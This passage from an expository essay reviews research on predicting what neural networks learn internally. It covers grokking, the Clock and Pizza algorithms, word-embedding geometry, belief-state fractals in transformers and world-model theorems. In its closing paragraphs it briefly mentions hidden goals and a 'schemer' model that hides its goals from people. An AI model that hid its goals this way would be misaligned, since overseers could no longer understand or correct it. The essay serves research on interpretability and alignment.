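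The delay depended on the amount of data. When the training set contained at least 60% of the pairs, the network generalised at once. With 10% or 20%, it still hadn't generalised after 40,000 passes. Nanda and colleagues suggest an explanation based on simplicity, which follows the same logic as Marty and colleagues' compression theory. A memorised table grows with the training set (about 8,700 bits for 10% of the pairs and 26,000 for 30%), while a general rule takes the same number of bits regardless of the amount of data.

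The relevant measure of simplicity in training was the size of the weights. The sum of the squared weights fell as the general mechanism formed, and without weight decay or some other form of regularisation the network never generalised. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, which also favours small weights, didn't produce grokking at any of the three strengths tested. The researchers speculate that this penalty pushes the network to rely on a few hidden units, while the general algorithm needs many. So knowing that training favours small weights wasn't enough to predict even whether this network would generalise.

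*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly divides the possible solutions into circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. This division can help explain when a network stops memorising, but many circuits can implement the same general algorithm, and the division doesn't predict which one the network will learn.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the general algorithm from the trained weights. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds their angles. For a whole number k, which they call a frequency, let w = 360k/113 degrees. The algorithm then has four steps:

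1. Turn each input into a point on the circle, so that a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine the two points with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Repeat this for a few frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the candidate with the highest total.

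The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, and every other candidate scores less. The algorithm doesn't need to subtract 113 separately, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the same point.

We can work through 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. If k is 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further round than the one before. The number 5 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and 4 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The identities give

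cosine of the sum = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sine of the sum = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97,

which is the position of the number 2. The table shows the scores for all seven candidates. Modulo 7 there are only three distinct frequencies, because k and 7 − k give the same waves.

| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total for k = 1 and 2 | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
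| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to find the answer, but the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best candidates. Adding a second frequency raises that margin to 1.60, because the candidates that score high at one frequency score low at the other. Modulo 113, the margin from a single frequency is much smaller. A candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out.

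The transformer used five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a single frequency, and a weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was making the predictions worse overall.

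They could also track the algorithm as it developed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the network gradually came to use the five waves to answer the training examples, while its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. But they had identified the five frequencies from the finished network, and they say they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

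Four more runs with different random seeds all learned the same algorithm but used different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so even a correct prediction of the algorithm would not have identified which frequencies the network would use.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply cosines and sines of the two input numbers, and a transformer can do that with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in the input contributes. They trained a similar transformer with fixed attention, so that both numbers always contributed equally. It learned addition modulo 59 perfectly, but with a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

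The Pizza starts with the same circle, then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one straight line through the centre. In the example with seven numbers, the pairs that sum to 2 are 1 and 1, 4 and 5, 0 and 2, and 3 and 6. Their midpoints lie on a single line, at distances of 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 from the centre. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. The score for a candidate c is approximately

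|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The Clock's score is the second factor alone. The Pizza's score also includes the first factor, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so its signal for 3 + 6 is only a quarter as strong as for 4 + 5. The signal is weakest for pairs that lie almost opposite each other on the circle, and the network compensates by using several circles. The fixed-attention network got all of the sums right with six circles, but only 32.8% when only one was left.

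The two networks give the same answer to every sum, but the sizes of their scores show which algorithm each one runs. For each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then mixed fixed and ordinary attention in gradually varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the Pizza, networks with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock, and the change between them was sharp. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention.

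This explanation appeals to a kind of simplicity, since the network builds its algorithm from the operations its architecture performs most easily. But this simplicity depends on the architecture rather than on addition. The Clock and the Pizza compute the same function, so the function's Kolmogorov complexity can't distinguish them.

Many networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34.31% arranged the numbers in clear circles. The share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. To count as clear circles, single waves had to account for at least 99.5% of the four main directions in which the representations of the numbers varied. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later study. Nanda and colleagues,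 however, had found some version of the wave algorithm in every generalising network they trained with weight decay. A forecast that networks would use waves might therefore have been right for Nanda's networks but wrong for many of Zhong's.

The training method also affects how many frequencies a network depends on. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares several learning rules on addition modulo 31. A network trained with one of the alternative rules depended on its leading frequencies, as the standard network did, but spread this dependence over more of them.

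### The dispute over permutations

Addition modulo 113 is a group, meaning a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every combination can be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the wave algorithm to groups in general. They proposed that a network represents each element by a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element, and that it multiplies the matrices of its two inputs and selects the element whose matrix matches the product. A rotation of a circle can be written as a two-by-two matrix, so the Clock is a special case.

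Dashiell Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They found circuits that sort permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all the permutations that move object 4 to position 2". If one permutation moves object 4 to position 2 and the next moves whatever is in position 2 to position 3, their combination moves object 4 to position 3. A network that tracks enough facts of this kind can identify the combined permutation without multiplying general matrices.

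The two descriptions overlap. We can write a permutation as a table of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in row 3 of column 4 if it moves object 4 to position 3. Multiplying two such tables as matrices gives the table of the combined permutation, and each entry records whether the permutation belongs to a certain coset. In this case, the same calculation can be described as matrix multiplication or as tracking cosets. This helps explain how careful researchers could study similar networks and disagree, though it doesn't settle which account fits the trained networks better. Méloux and colleagues ran into the same problem in much smaller networks.

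Later writers disagree about how the dispute ended. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) say in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the coset findings refuted the claim that all such networks multiply matrices. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) say in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two descriptions in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. It is therefore still unclear whether someone who predicted matrix multiplication before training would have been right.

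### One template for the variants

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions in plain feedforward networks are all versions of one abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem about a large modulus into problems about its factors. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, so those two remainders are enough to identify it.

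A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors that would split the numbers into equal groups, but a wave can group them approximately. At frequency 14, adding 8 to a number moves its point 112/113 of a full turn, because 8 × 14 = 112. The wave therefore has nearly the same value at 0, 8 and 16, and the value changes slowly with each further step of 8. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and the right answer is the number that the sets from several frequencies share.

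They also explain why a few frequencies are enough, by proving that the number of random frequencies needed to put the right answer clearly ahead of every other candidate grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula implies that six random frequencies modulo 113 have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.6. For a modulus ten times as large, eight frequencies give at least as large a lead per frequency with the same probability. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically, for both prime and composite moduli.

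McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus had factors. Networks trained modulo 66 did favour frequencies that divide 66, but they often learned only one of these alongside others that don't divide it, and the two kinds of hidden unit behaved alike. The researchers then loosened their hypothesis to fit, which gave them the template. This is reasonable, but it means that, at least for modular addition, the approximate theorem explains known results rather than predicting them. They have since made a prediction by conjecturing that networks will learn exact or approximate coset circuits for every group. So far they have support from two extremes, modular addition and (through Stander's work) permutations, but they haven't tested the groups in between.

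*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a geometric version of the same idea. A pair of points on a circle corresponds to one point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and addition maps the torus back to a circle. Under this hypothesis, the Clock and the Pizza compute the same map through different intermediate steps.

Unifying the algorithms in this way makes the prediction less detailed, as Wentworth's broad definition of search did. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that the Clock and the Pizza are very different circuits. Someone who knows only the template can't tell that one network will have a weak signal for 3 + 6 and another won't.

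### Deriving the waves from theory

Most theories of why networks learn waves came after researchers had found the waves. Also in 2023, Andrey Gromov wrote down weights that let a network with one hidden layer of squaring units solve modular addition, with each unit following a single wave. This showed that the solution exists, but it didn't show that training will reach it.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that this kind of solution has the largest possible margin. The margin is the right answer's lead in score over the highest-scoring wrong answer, for weights of a fixed size. Maximising it is much the same as finding the smallest weights that achieve a given lead, so the result is a prediction based on simplicity, measured by weight norm. In the largest-margin solution, every hidden unit follows one frequency, and the network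 uses all of them. The table for modulus 7 shows why more frequencies help. With all three, every wrong answer has the same low score. Modulo 113, if the waves share a fixed total strength of 1, a single frequency gives a lead of only 0.0015, while all 56 together give about 1.01.

The theorem assumes one hidden layer, units that square their input, and training that reaches the largest possible margin. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer use every frequency if each number enters as a fixed code. Adding a second hidden layer, or letting the network learn its own representation of each number, reduced the number of frequencies to a handful. The researchers say they don't know why. Someone applying the theorem to Nanda's transformer would have correctly predicted the waves but expected 56 frequencies instead of five.

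Jeong and colleagues use the symmetry of the task instead of the margin. Certain ways of relabeling a group's elements leave the multiplication rule unchanged, and they argue that the network's representation should have the same symmetry. They prove that only a short list of subspaces (restricted sets of directions in which the representations can vary) has it. From this list, they keep only the subspaces that distinguish every element and preserve the whole structure of the parts they use. For the group of 120 permutations of five objects, two minimal candidates remain, each with 16 dimensions out of 120. Anyone can calculate them from the multiplication table before training.

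In 20 ordinary runs on this task, the networks memorised their training examples within 390 steps but took a median of 64,050 to generalise. When Jeong and colleagues confined the representations to one of the calculated subspaces, the median fell to 150. They also started some networks partly inside the subspace and fitted a curve to the delays. The curve predicted a median of 63,158 steps for the ordinary runs, an error of 1.4%. This is progress on predicting the timing, which Nanda's group couldn't do, although individual runs took from 27,600 to 160,500 steps.

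The calculation predicts less about addition modulo a prime. Any single frequency distinguishes all the numbers, so any selection from the 56 frequencies meets the conditions. The calculation also doesn't predict whether a network will learn the Clock or the Pizza, because both start from the same circles.

### Which waves win

Other theories follow the course of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks with squaring units that start from very small weights. In their account, hidden units stay almost dormant while they slowly turn towards useful directions. One unit then grows rapidly, the loss drops, and the remaining dormant units resume turning. For modular addition, the network learns waves in decreasing order of their coefficients. This order is definite only if the coefficients differ, which they do not when the code gives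 each number its own symbol, because such a code contains every frequency at equal strength.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) extends this kind of analysis to groups in general. It proves that in a two-layer network with random initial weights, an idealised form of gradient descent leads each hidden unit to a single irreducible representation, the general counterpart of a frequency. For groups like modular addition, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, random initial weights lead the units to spread evenly over all the frequencies. Like the margin theorem, this result identifies the kind of feature the network learns but doesn't explain why some networks end up with only a few frequencies.

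In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that earlier accounts of training assume the weights should be described as waves, and they try to derive the waves from the training data instead. For each value of the first input a, they tabulate how often each second input b occurs with each answer. In modular addition, each table is a shift, because the answer is b moved along by a. Sines and cosines are the patterns that keep their shape under every shift. If the network has two layers and starts from small weights, each frequency in each hidden unit therefore grows almost independently of the others.

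A simplified version of their equations shows what happens next. A hidden unit has three wave strengths at each frequency, one for each input and one for the output, and the growth of each depends on the product of the other two. If all three equal u, then

rate of change of u = C u² − λ u,

where C depends on the data and λ is the weight decay. With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, a wave that starts at 0.12 grows and one that starts at 0.08 dies away. Because growth depends on the square of u, a small early lead quickly becomes a large one, and each surviving unit ends up with one dominant frequency. In experiments with 10% of the training labels replaced at random, weight decay shrank most units towards zero, while the few that grew were close to pure waves. Without weight decay, the network fitted every label, including the random ones, and got none of the new sums right.

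Wang and colleagues already knew that networks learn waves when they derived this result, but they say the same method predicted which frequency would appear in networks trained on another task, XOR. Their derivation applies only while the weights are small, and it covers a simpler network than Nanda's transformer.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes a lottery among the frequencies in each hidden unit. The winner depends on each wave's initial strength and on how well its phases line up across the layers. Simplicity can't determine which frequency wins, because modulo any prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other without changing the task. For example, multiplying every number by 3 modulo 7 turns the true sum 5 + 4 = 2 into another true sum, 1 + 5 = 6, and turns a wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency 2. Relabelling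 also leaves the distribution of the random initial weights unchanged, so every frequency is equally likely to win before the weights are drawn. Forecasting the winners would require examining the initial weights.

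## Inner structure derived in advance and then checked

Researchers found the waves in modular addition by examining the insides of trained networks, and most of the theory came later. In other settings, they first calculated from the data or the task what a trained network should contain, and then looked for it. Some of these predictions are detailed enough to specify the shape that a set of internal representations will form.

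### Patterns learned in order of strength

The oldest case is the deep linear network, where each layer only takes weighted sums of its inputs, with no nonlinearity such as ReLU between layers. Stacking such layers doesn't let the network compute anything a single layer couldn't. Training is still complicated, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the whole course of training for a network with one hidden layer.

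They start from a table of correlations between every input and every output in the training data. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength, s. In data about living things, for example, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants, which differ in many ways, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

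For each pattern, the problem reduces to two weights, one into the hidden layer and one out of it, whose product u has to grow until it equals s. If the two weights start out equal, and one unit of time is the inverse of the step size, then

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow while u is near zero, speeds up, and slows down again as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀),

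and the pattern reaches half its final size at time ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s).

Suppose the data contain one pattern of strength 3 and one of strength 1, and both start at 0.001 in the network. The stronger pattern reaches half its final size at time ln(2,999)/6 ≈ 1.33, and the weaker one at ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. At time 2, the network has learned 98% of the stronger pattern but only 5% of the weaker one.

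If training stops at time 2, the network has learned fewer separate patterns than the data contain, so its solution is simpler in the sense of having lower rank. Saxe and colleagues derived this preference for simplicity from how fast the weights grow, rather than assuming it. The preference is temporary unless the hidden layer is too narrow to hold every pattern. A network with ten hidden units, for example, ends up with only the ten strongest.

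The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs, very small steps, and initial weights that already line up with the patterns. To test it without aligned initial weights, Saxe and colleagues trained networks from small random weights on 32 inputs, each with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. The patterns grew roughly as the formula predicts, both in a linear network and in one with tanh units, though the researchers expect the match for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem. The solution works for any rotation of the hidden layer, so it predicts the patterns and their timing but not which hidden units will represent them.

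### Word vectors calculated from word counts

A similar calculation works for word2vec, a method published in 2013 that people have used on real text. Word2vec gives every word a list of numbers called its embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings so that two words have a large product (multiply the lists entry by entry and add the results) if they often appear near each other. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derived the embeddings from word counts.

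Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. If the words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. A table M records how far each pair departs from this:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)).

A pair that appears together three times as often as chance scores 1, an unrelated pair scores 0, and a pair that never appears together scores −2.

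Karkada and colleagues showed that a simplified word2vec learns the strongest patterns in this table, as many as there are numbers in each embedding. It learns them one at a time, strongest first, along the same S-shaped curves as a deep linear network. The simplified version uses an approximation to the loss that is accurate for small weights, and it treats all pairs of words as equally important. To extend the result from specially aligned initial weights to random ones, they rely on an argument that they believe can be made rigorous but haven't fully proved.

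Anyone can therefore calculate the embeddings without training a network. The researchers tested this on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and representing each word with 200 numbers. The table shows the share of standard analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", that each set of embeddings completed correctly.

| Source of the embeddings | Analogies completed |
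|---|---|
| Word2vec, trained | 68.0% |
| Simplified word2vec, trained | 65.1% |
| Strongest patterns of M, calculated | 66.3% |
| Pointwise mutual information without negative values, calculated | 50.6% |
| Pointwise mutual information, calculated | 8.4% |

The bottom row shows why the theory had to include training. Researchers already knew that word2vec's loss is lowest when the product for each pair of words equals log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)), the pair's pointwise mutual information. Embeddings with only 200 numbers per word can't achieve this for every pair. The usual least-squares approximation mostly fits pairs that hardly ever appear together, because their logarithms are hugely negative. Gradient descent reaches a quite different solution, far from the ideal table, so a forecast based only on the data and the point of lowest loss would have been very bad.

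The strongest patterns have recognisable subjects. The first three are closest to people's names, words about government, and words about geography, and a later one is closest to words about war. By the hundredth pattern, the closest words have no obvious theme.

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) explain why word embeddings can solve analogies, such as why king − man + woman gives a result close to queen. They assume that words have yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and that these attributes determine which words appear together. The model also explains a puzzling earlier finding, that the analogy still works after every co-occurrence of pairs such as "king" and "queen" is removed from the text. Both words keep their attributes, which still affect how often they appear with other words.

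### Why the months form a circle

Several groups had found that large language models represent the months of the year in a circle and historical years along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from word counts. It assumes that how often two months appear together, compared with chance, depends only on the time between them. April and June should then appear together about as often, relative to chance, as September and November, and this roughly holds in counts from real text.

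A table with this symmetry always splits into sines and cosines, for the same reason that waves suit the shifts in modular addition. If the association between months fades exponentially with the time between them, the size of the wave that completes n cycles a year is approximately

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. This is the only free number in the formula. If the association falls by a factor of about 2.7 every three months, σ is 0.5, and the yearly wave has about three times the variance of the twice-yearly one. The two main directions in the embeddings are then the cosine and sine of the yearly wave, and together they draw a circle. Years don't wrap round, so the same calculation gives them an open curve with ripples.

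The predicted shapes closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. These shapes were already known, but the theory also made new predictions that were correct. The embeddings of years, plotted along any two of their main directions, formed Lissajous curves, the looping figures that come from combining two waves. A linear probe for the date also improved at the predicted rate as it used more directions.

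When Karkada and colleagues left out all the counts of how often months appear together, the calculated embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. The months' associations with words whose use also varies by season, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to restore it. Adding numbers such as "one" and "two" instead of seasonal words did not.

The theory gives each word a single embedding, whereas a language model adjusts its representation to the context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the prompt makes the meaning clear, the model's representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. The theory doesn't explain how this happens, and it predicts the circle but not how the model uses it. Feucht and colleagues (2026) state in their title that the language model Llama "uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts", although a circle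 could support addition by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Counts of word pairs leave out most of what a text implies about what comes next. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tried to derive what a network needs to represent to predict whole sequences. They used hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. In one example, the process cycles through three states. State A always emits 0, B always emits 1, and C emits either at random. An observer sees only a string such as 011010 and has to work out where in the cycle the process is.

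The observer starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 0. B couldn't have emitted it, and A was twice as likely to emit it as C, so the process was in A with probability 2/3 and in C with probability 1/3. It has since moved on by one state, so it is now in B with probability 2/3 and in A with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is 1, it must have been in B, and is now certainly in C. In general,

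new belief = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x)),

where η is the old belief, written as a list of probabilities, and T(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state.

At the start, and again after 01, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The symbol after that could be either at the start, but must be 0 after 01. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would represent the full belief.

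With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols. Each symbol moves the belief from its current position towards one region of the triangle. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller copies of itself. A process with only three states can therefore require infinitely many distinct beliefs, so a simple source of data doesn't guarantee a simple representation.

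At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. In this network the list had 64 entries. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that came closest to satisfying

belief = W × activations + c.

When they plotted the results, the predicted fractal appeared. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and checked it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone wasn't creating the fractal.

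Another process emits two random bits and then a third bit that indicates whether the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations followed distances between these beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they followed distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The match with the beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

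This is a successful prediction at the fourth level, because it concerns a particular representation inside the network and was derived from the process that generated the data. But the theory explains only part of what the experiment found. It proves that an optimal recurrent network must keep this information, but only suggests the same for transformers, and it doesn't require the representation to be linear. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so something about training must favour the linear form. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs or how it updates them.

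### What attention does to the beliefs

The belief rule processes one symbol at a time, with each step depending on the result of the last, whereas attention uses all the earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied how a single-layer transformer handles this mismatch. Its final activations formed the expected fractal, but the activations just after attention formed a different one.

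They explained this intermediate fractal by assuming that attention treats each symbol separately and adds up the corrections:

intermediate belief = starting belief + sum over symbols of (belief given that symbol alone − starting belief).

For example, in the cycle of A, B and C, the correct belief after 10 is 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B. The 0 by itself implies 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The earlier 1 by itself implies 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Adding the corrections gives 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B and −1/3 for C. A probability can't be negative, so this point lies outside the triangle, and the rest of the layer has to move it back.

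For Mess3, the formula also predicts how much attention each earlier symbol gets. The weight should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step back, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so a symbol five steps further back gets about a twentieth of the weight. The trained network's attention closely followed this decay and hardly depended on which symbols it was attending to. The vectors that attention added also matched the theory.

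If x is more than a third, the factor becomes negative and the influence of past symbols alternates in sign. A single attention head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. According to the theory, several heads produce it together, with their outputs added up.

Here the theory predicts much of the computation as well as the representation. But Piotrowski and colleagues had already seen the unexpected fractal and examined the attention heads when they looked for an equation to describe them. They also had to modify the rule for optimal prediction to allow for how attention works, so the data alone would not have been enough to predict the structure.

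### Separate beliefs for separate processes

Real text reflects many processes at once, and a network could represent them together or separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) compared the two. If five independent processes have three hidden dimensions each, a combined belief varies in 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. Both carry the same information, so we can't tell from predictive accuracy which one a network uses.

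The researchers gave each combination of the five processes' outputs its own symbol, 432 in all, and nothing in the data indicated that the symbols had parts. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas a combined belief would have required 135. A larger network with room for all 242 dimensions of the combined belief gave similar results.

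They then made the processes slightly dependent, so that separate beliefs lost some accuracy. The networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later in training. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to two agents that respond to each other. It proves that beliefs about the two agents can stay separate if they start out independent, and reports that trained transformers do represent these beliefs separately.

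This is the clearest case of a preference for simplicity helping to predict inner structure. The researchers chose the measure, the number of dimensions, in advance and calculated both candidate structures. But the candidates came from the process that generated the data, and the preference served only to choose between them. The preference may also be for structures that suit a transformer's output layer rather than for compactness as such, since that layer produces log probabilities, which add up for independent processes.

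### World models that competence requires

Another approach is to prove that any agent with certain abilities must contain a world model, whatever its architecture or training. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of how its data arise. For example, an agent might learn that a falling barometer comes before a storm. To do well after somebody tampers with the barometer, it also has to know that the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

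*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The agent receives a goal, which may take many steps to reach, and acts in an environment where each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. If the agent is competent at a wide enough range of such goals, the paper's algorithm can recover those probabilities from its choices.

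To see how choices can reveal a probability, suppose that pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. We ask an agent to choose whether its goal for the next 100 pushes is to open the door at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so it will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above. We can find the 70% by seeing where the agent switches as k increases.

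The range of goals is essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to learn the probabilities. If one door opens 70% of the time and another 40%, the agent's choice of the first shows only that the first is more likely to open. Even the full set of probabilities leaves out some causal facts. If two parts of the environment always change together after an action, the probabilities don't show whether one causes the other. The 2024 theorem requires more causal knowledge because it assumes that the agent still succeeds when the environment is altered so that the two parts no longer change together.

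An older theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage shows that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it had beliefs and maximised expected utility. Those beliefs are the ones that would explain its choices, and they could be wrong. The newer theorems concern a model of the real environment, which must be roughly accurate if the agent succeeds. Judging by its title, the 2026 paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to environments that are random and only partly observable.

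"Contain" has a weak meaning here. A table that listed the right action for every goal in every situation would give the same answers about the door as the agent, so it would contain the same world model. The theorem concerns the function an agent computes and doesn't restrict the mechanism, so it doesn't imply that a network has a separate component that represents the world, or that it uses one to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term "world model" to many things, from video generators to policies that contain a model only implicitly.

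Hubinger's argument about hidden goals assumes that a capable model has a world model, and the theorems support that assumption, at least in this weak sense. The theorems don't determine how an agent finds good actions. They also can't predict its objective, because the 2025 theorem assumes that somebody gives the agent its goals.

### The case for a theory of deep learning

Results like these have encouraged some researchers to expect a general theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that one is already emerging and proposes calling it "learning mechanics". The evidence it cites includes exactly solvable cases, such as deep linear networks; simpler descriptions that hold when networks become extremely wide or deep; simple laws found by experiment; methods for separating the effects of settings such as step size; and behaviour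 that recurs in many different systems. Karkada and Jacot are among the co-authors, so the argument comes from people who work on the theory.

They expect the theory to describe mainly averages and other coarse statistics, much as the physics of gases doesn't follow every molecule. They acknowledge that no single framework yet covers the solvable nonlinear cases, each of which captures only part of what real networks do. In their view, learning mechanics would be like physics, and the study of mechanisms inside trained networks would be like biology. Karkada and colleagues suggest a similar division in their paper on the months. Some researchers would predict the representations and basic operations that training produces, and others would work out how a model combines them into intelligent behaviour. If that division lasts, researchers will still have to discover a large model's algorithm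 by examining the model.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment showing that even a complete description of the data isn't always enough to predict what a network learns inside. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three, using the same data each time but scaling the network's output differently. When they multiplied the output by a small number, the hidden units turned towards the directions of the three units they were imitating. When they multiplied it by a large number, the loss still fell, but the hidden weights barely moved and the network didn't develop internal features that reflected the data.

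Given suitable training settings, though, most of the detail in all these predictions comes from the data or the task. The circle of months comes from how often months appear together, and the fractal comes from the process that generated the symbols. Someone who knew only that networks prefer simple functions couldn't have predicted either shape. When a preference for simplicity does appear, as in the order in which linear networks learn patterns, it is specific to the architecture and often follows from the mathematics of training.

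Nobody can write down the process that generates a large language model's training text. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief about such a process would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could keep only a compressed version, and they don't know which parts it would keep. The theories of belief states and world models can predict a structure because good performance requires it, but this doesn't help to distinguish a schemer, which hides its goals, from a sincere model.

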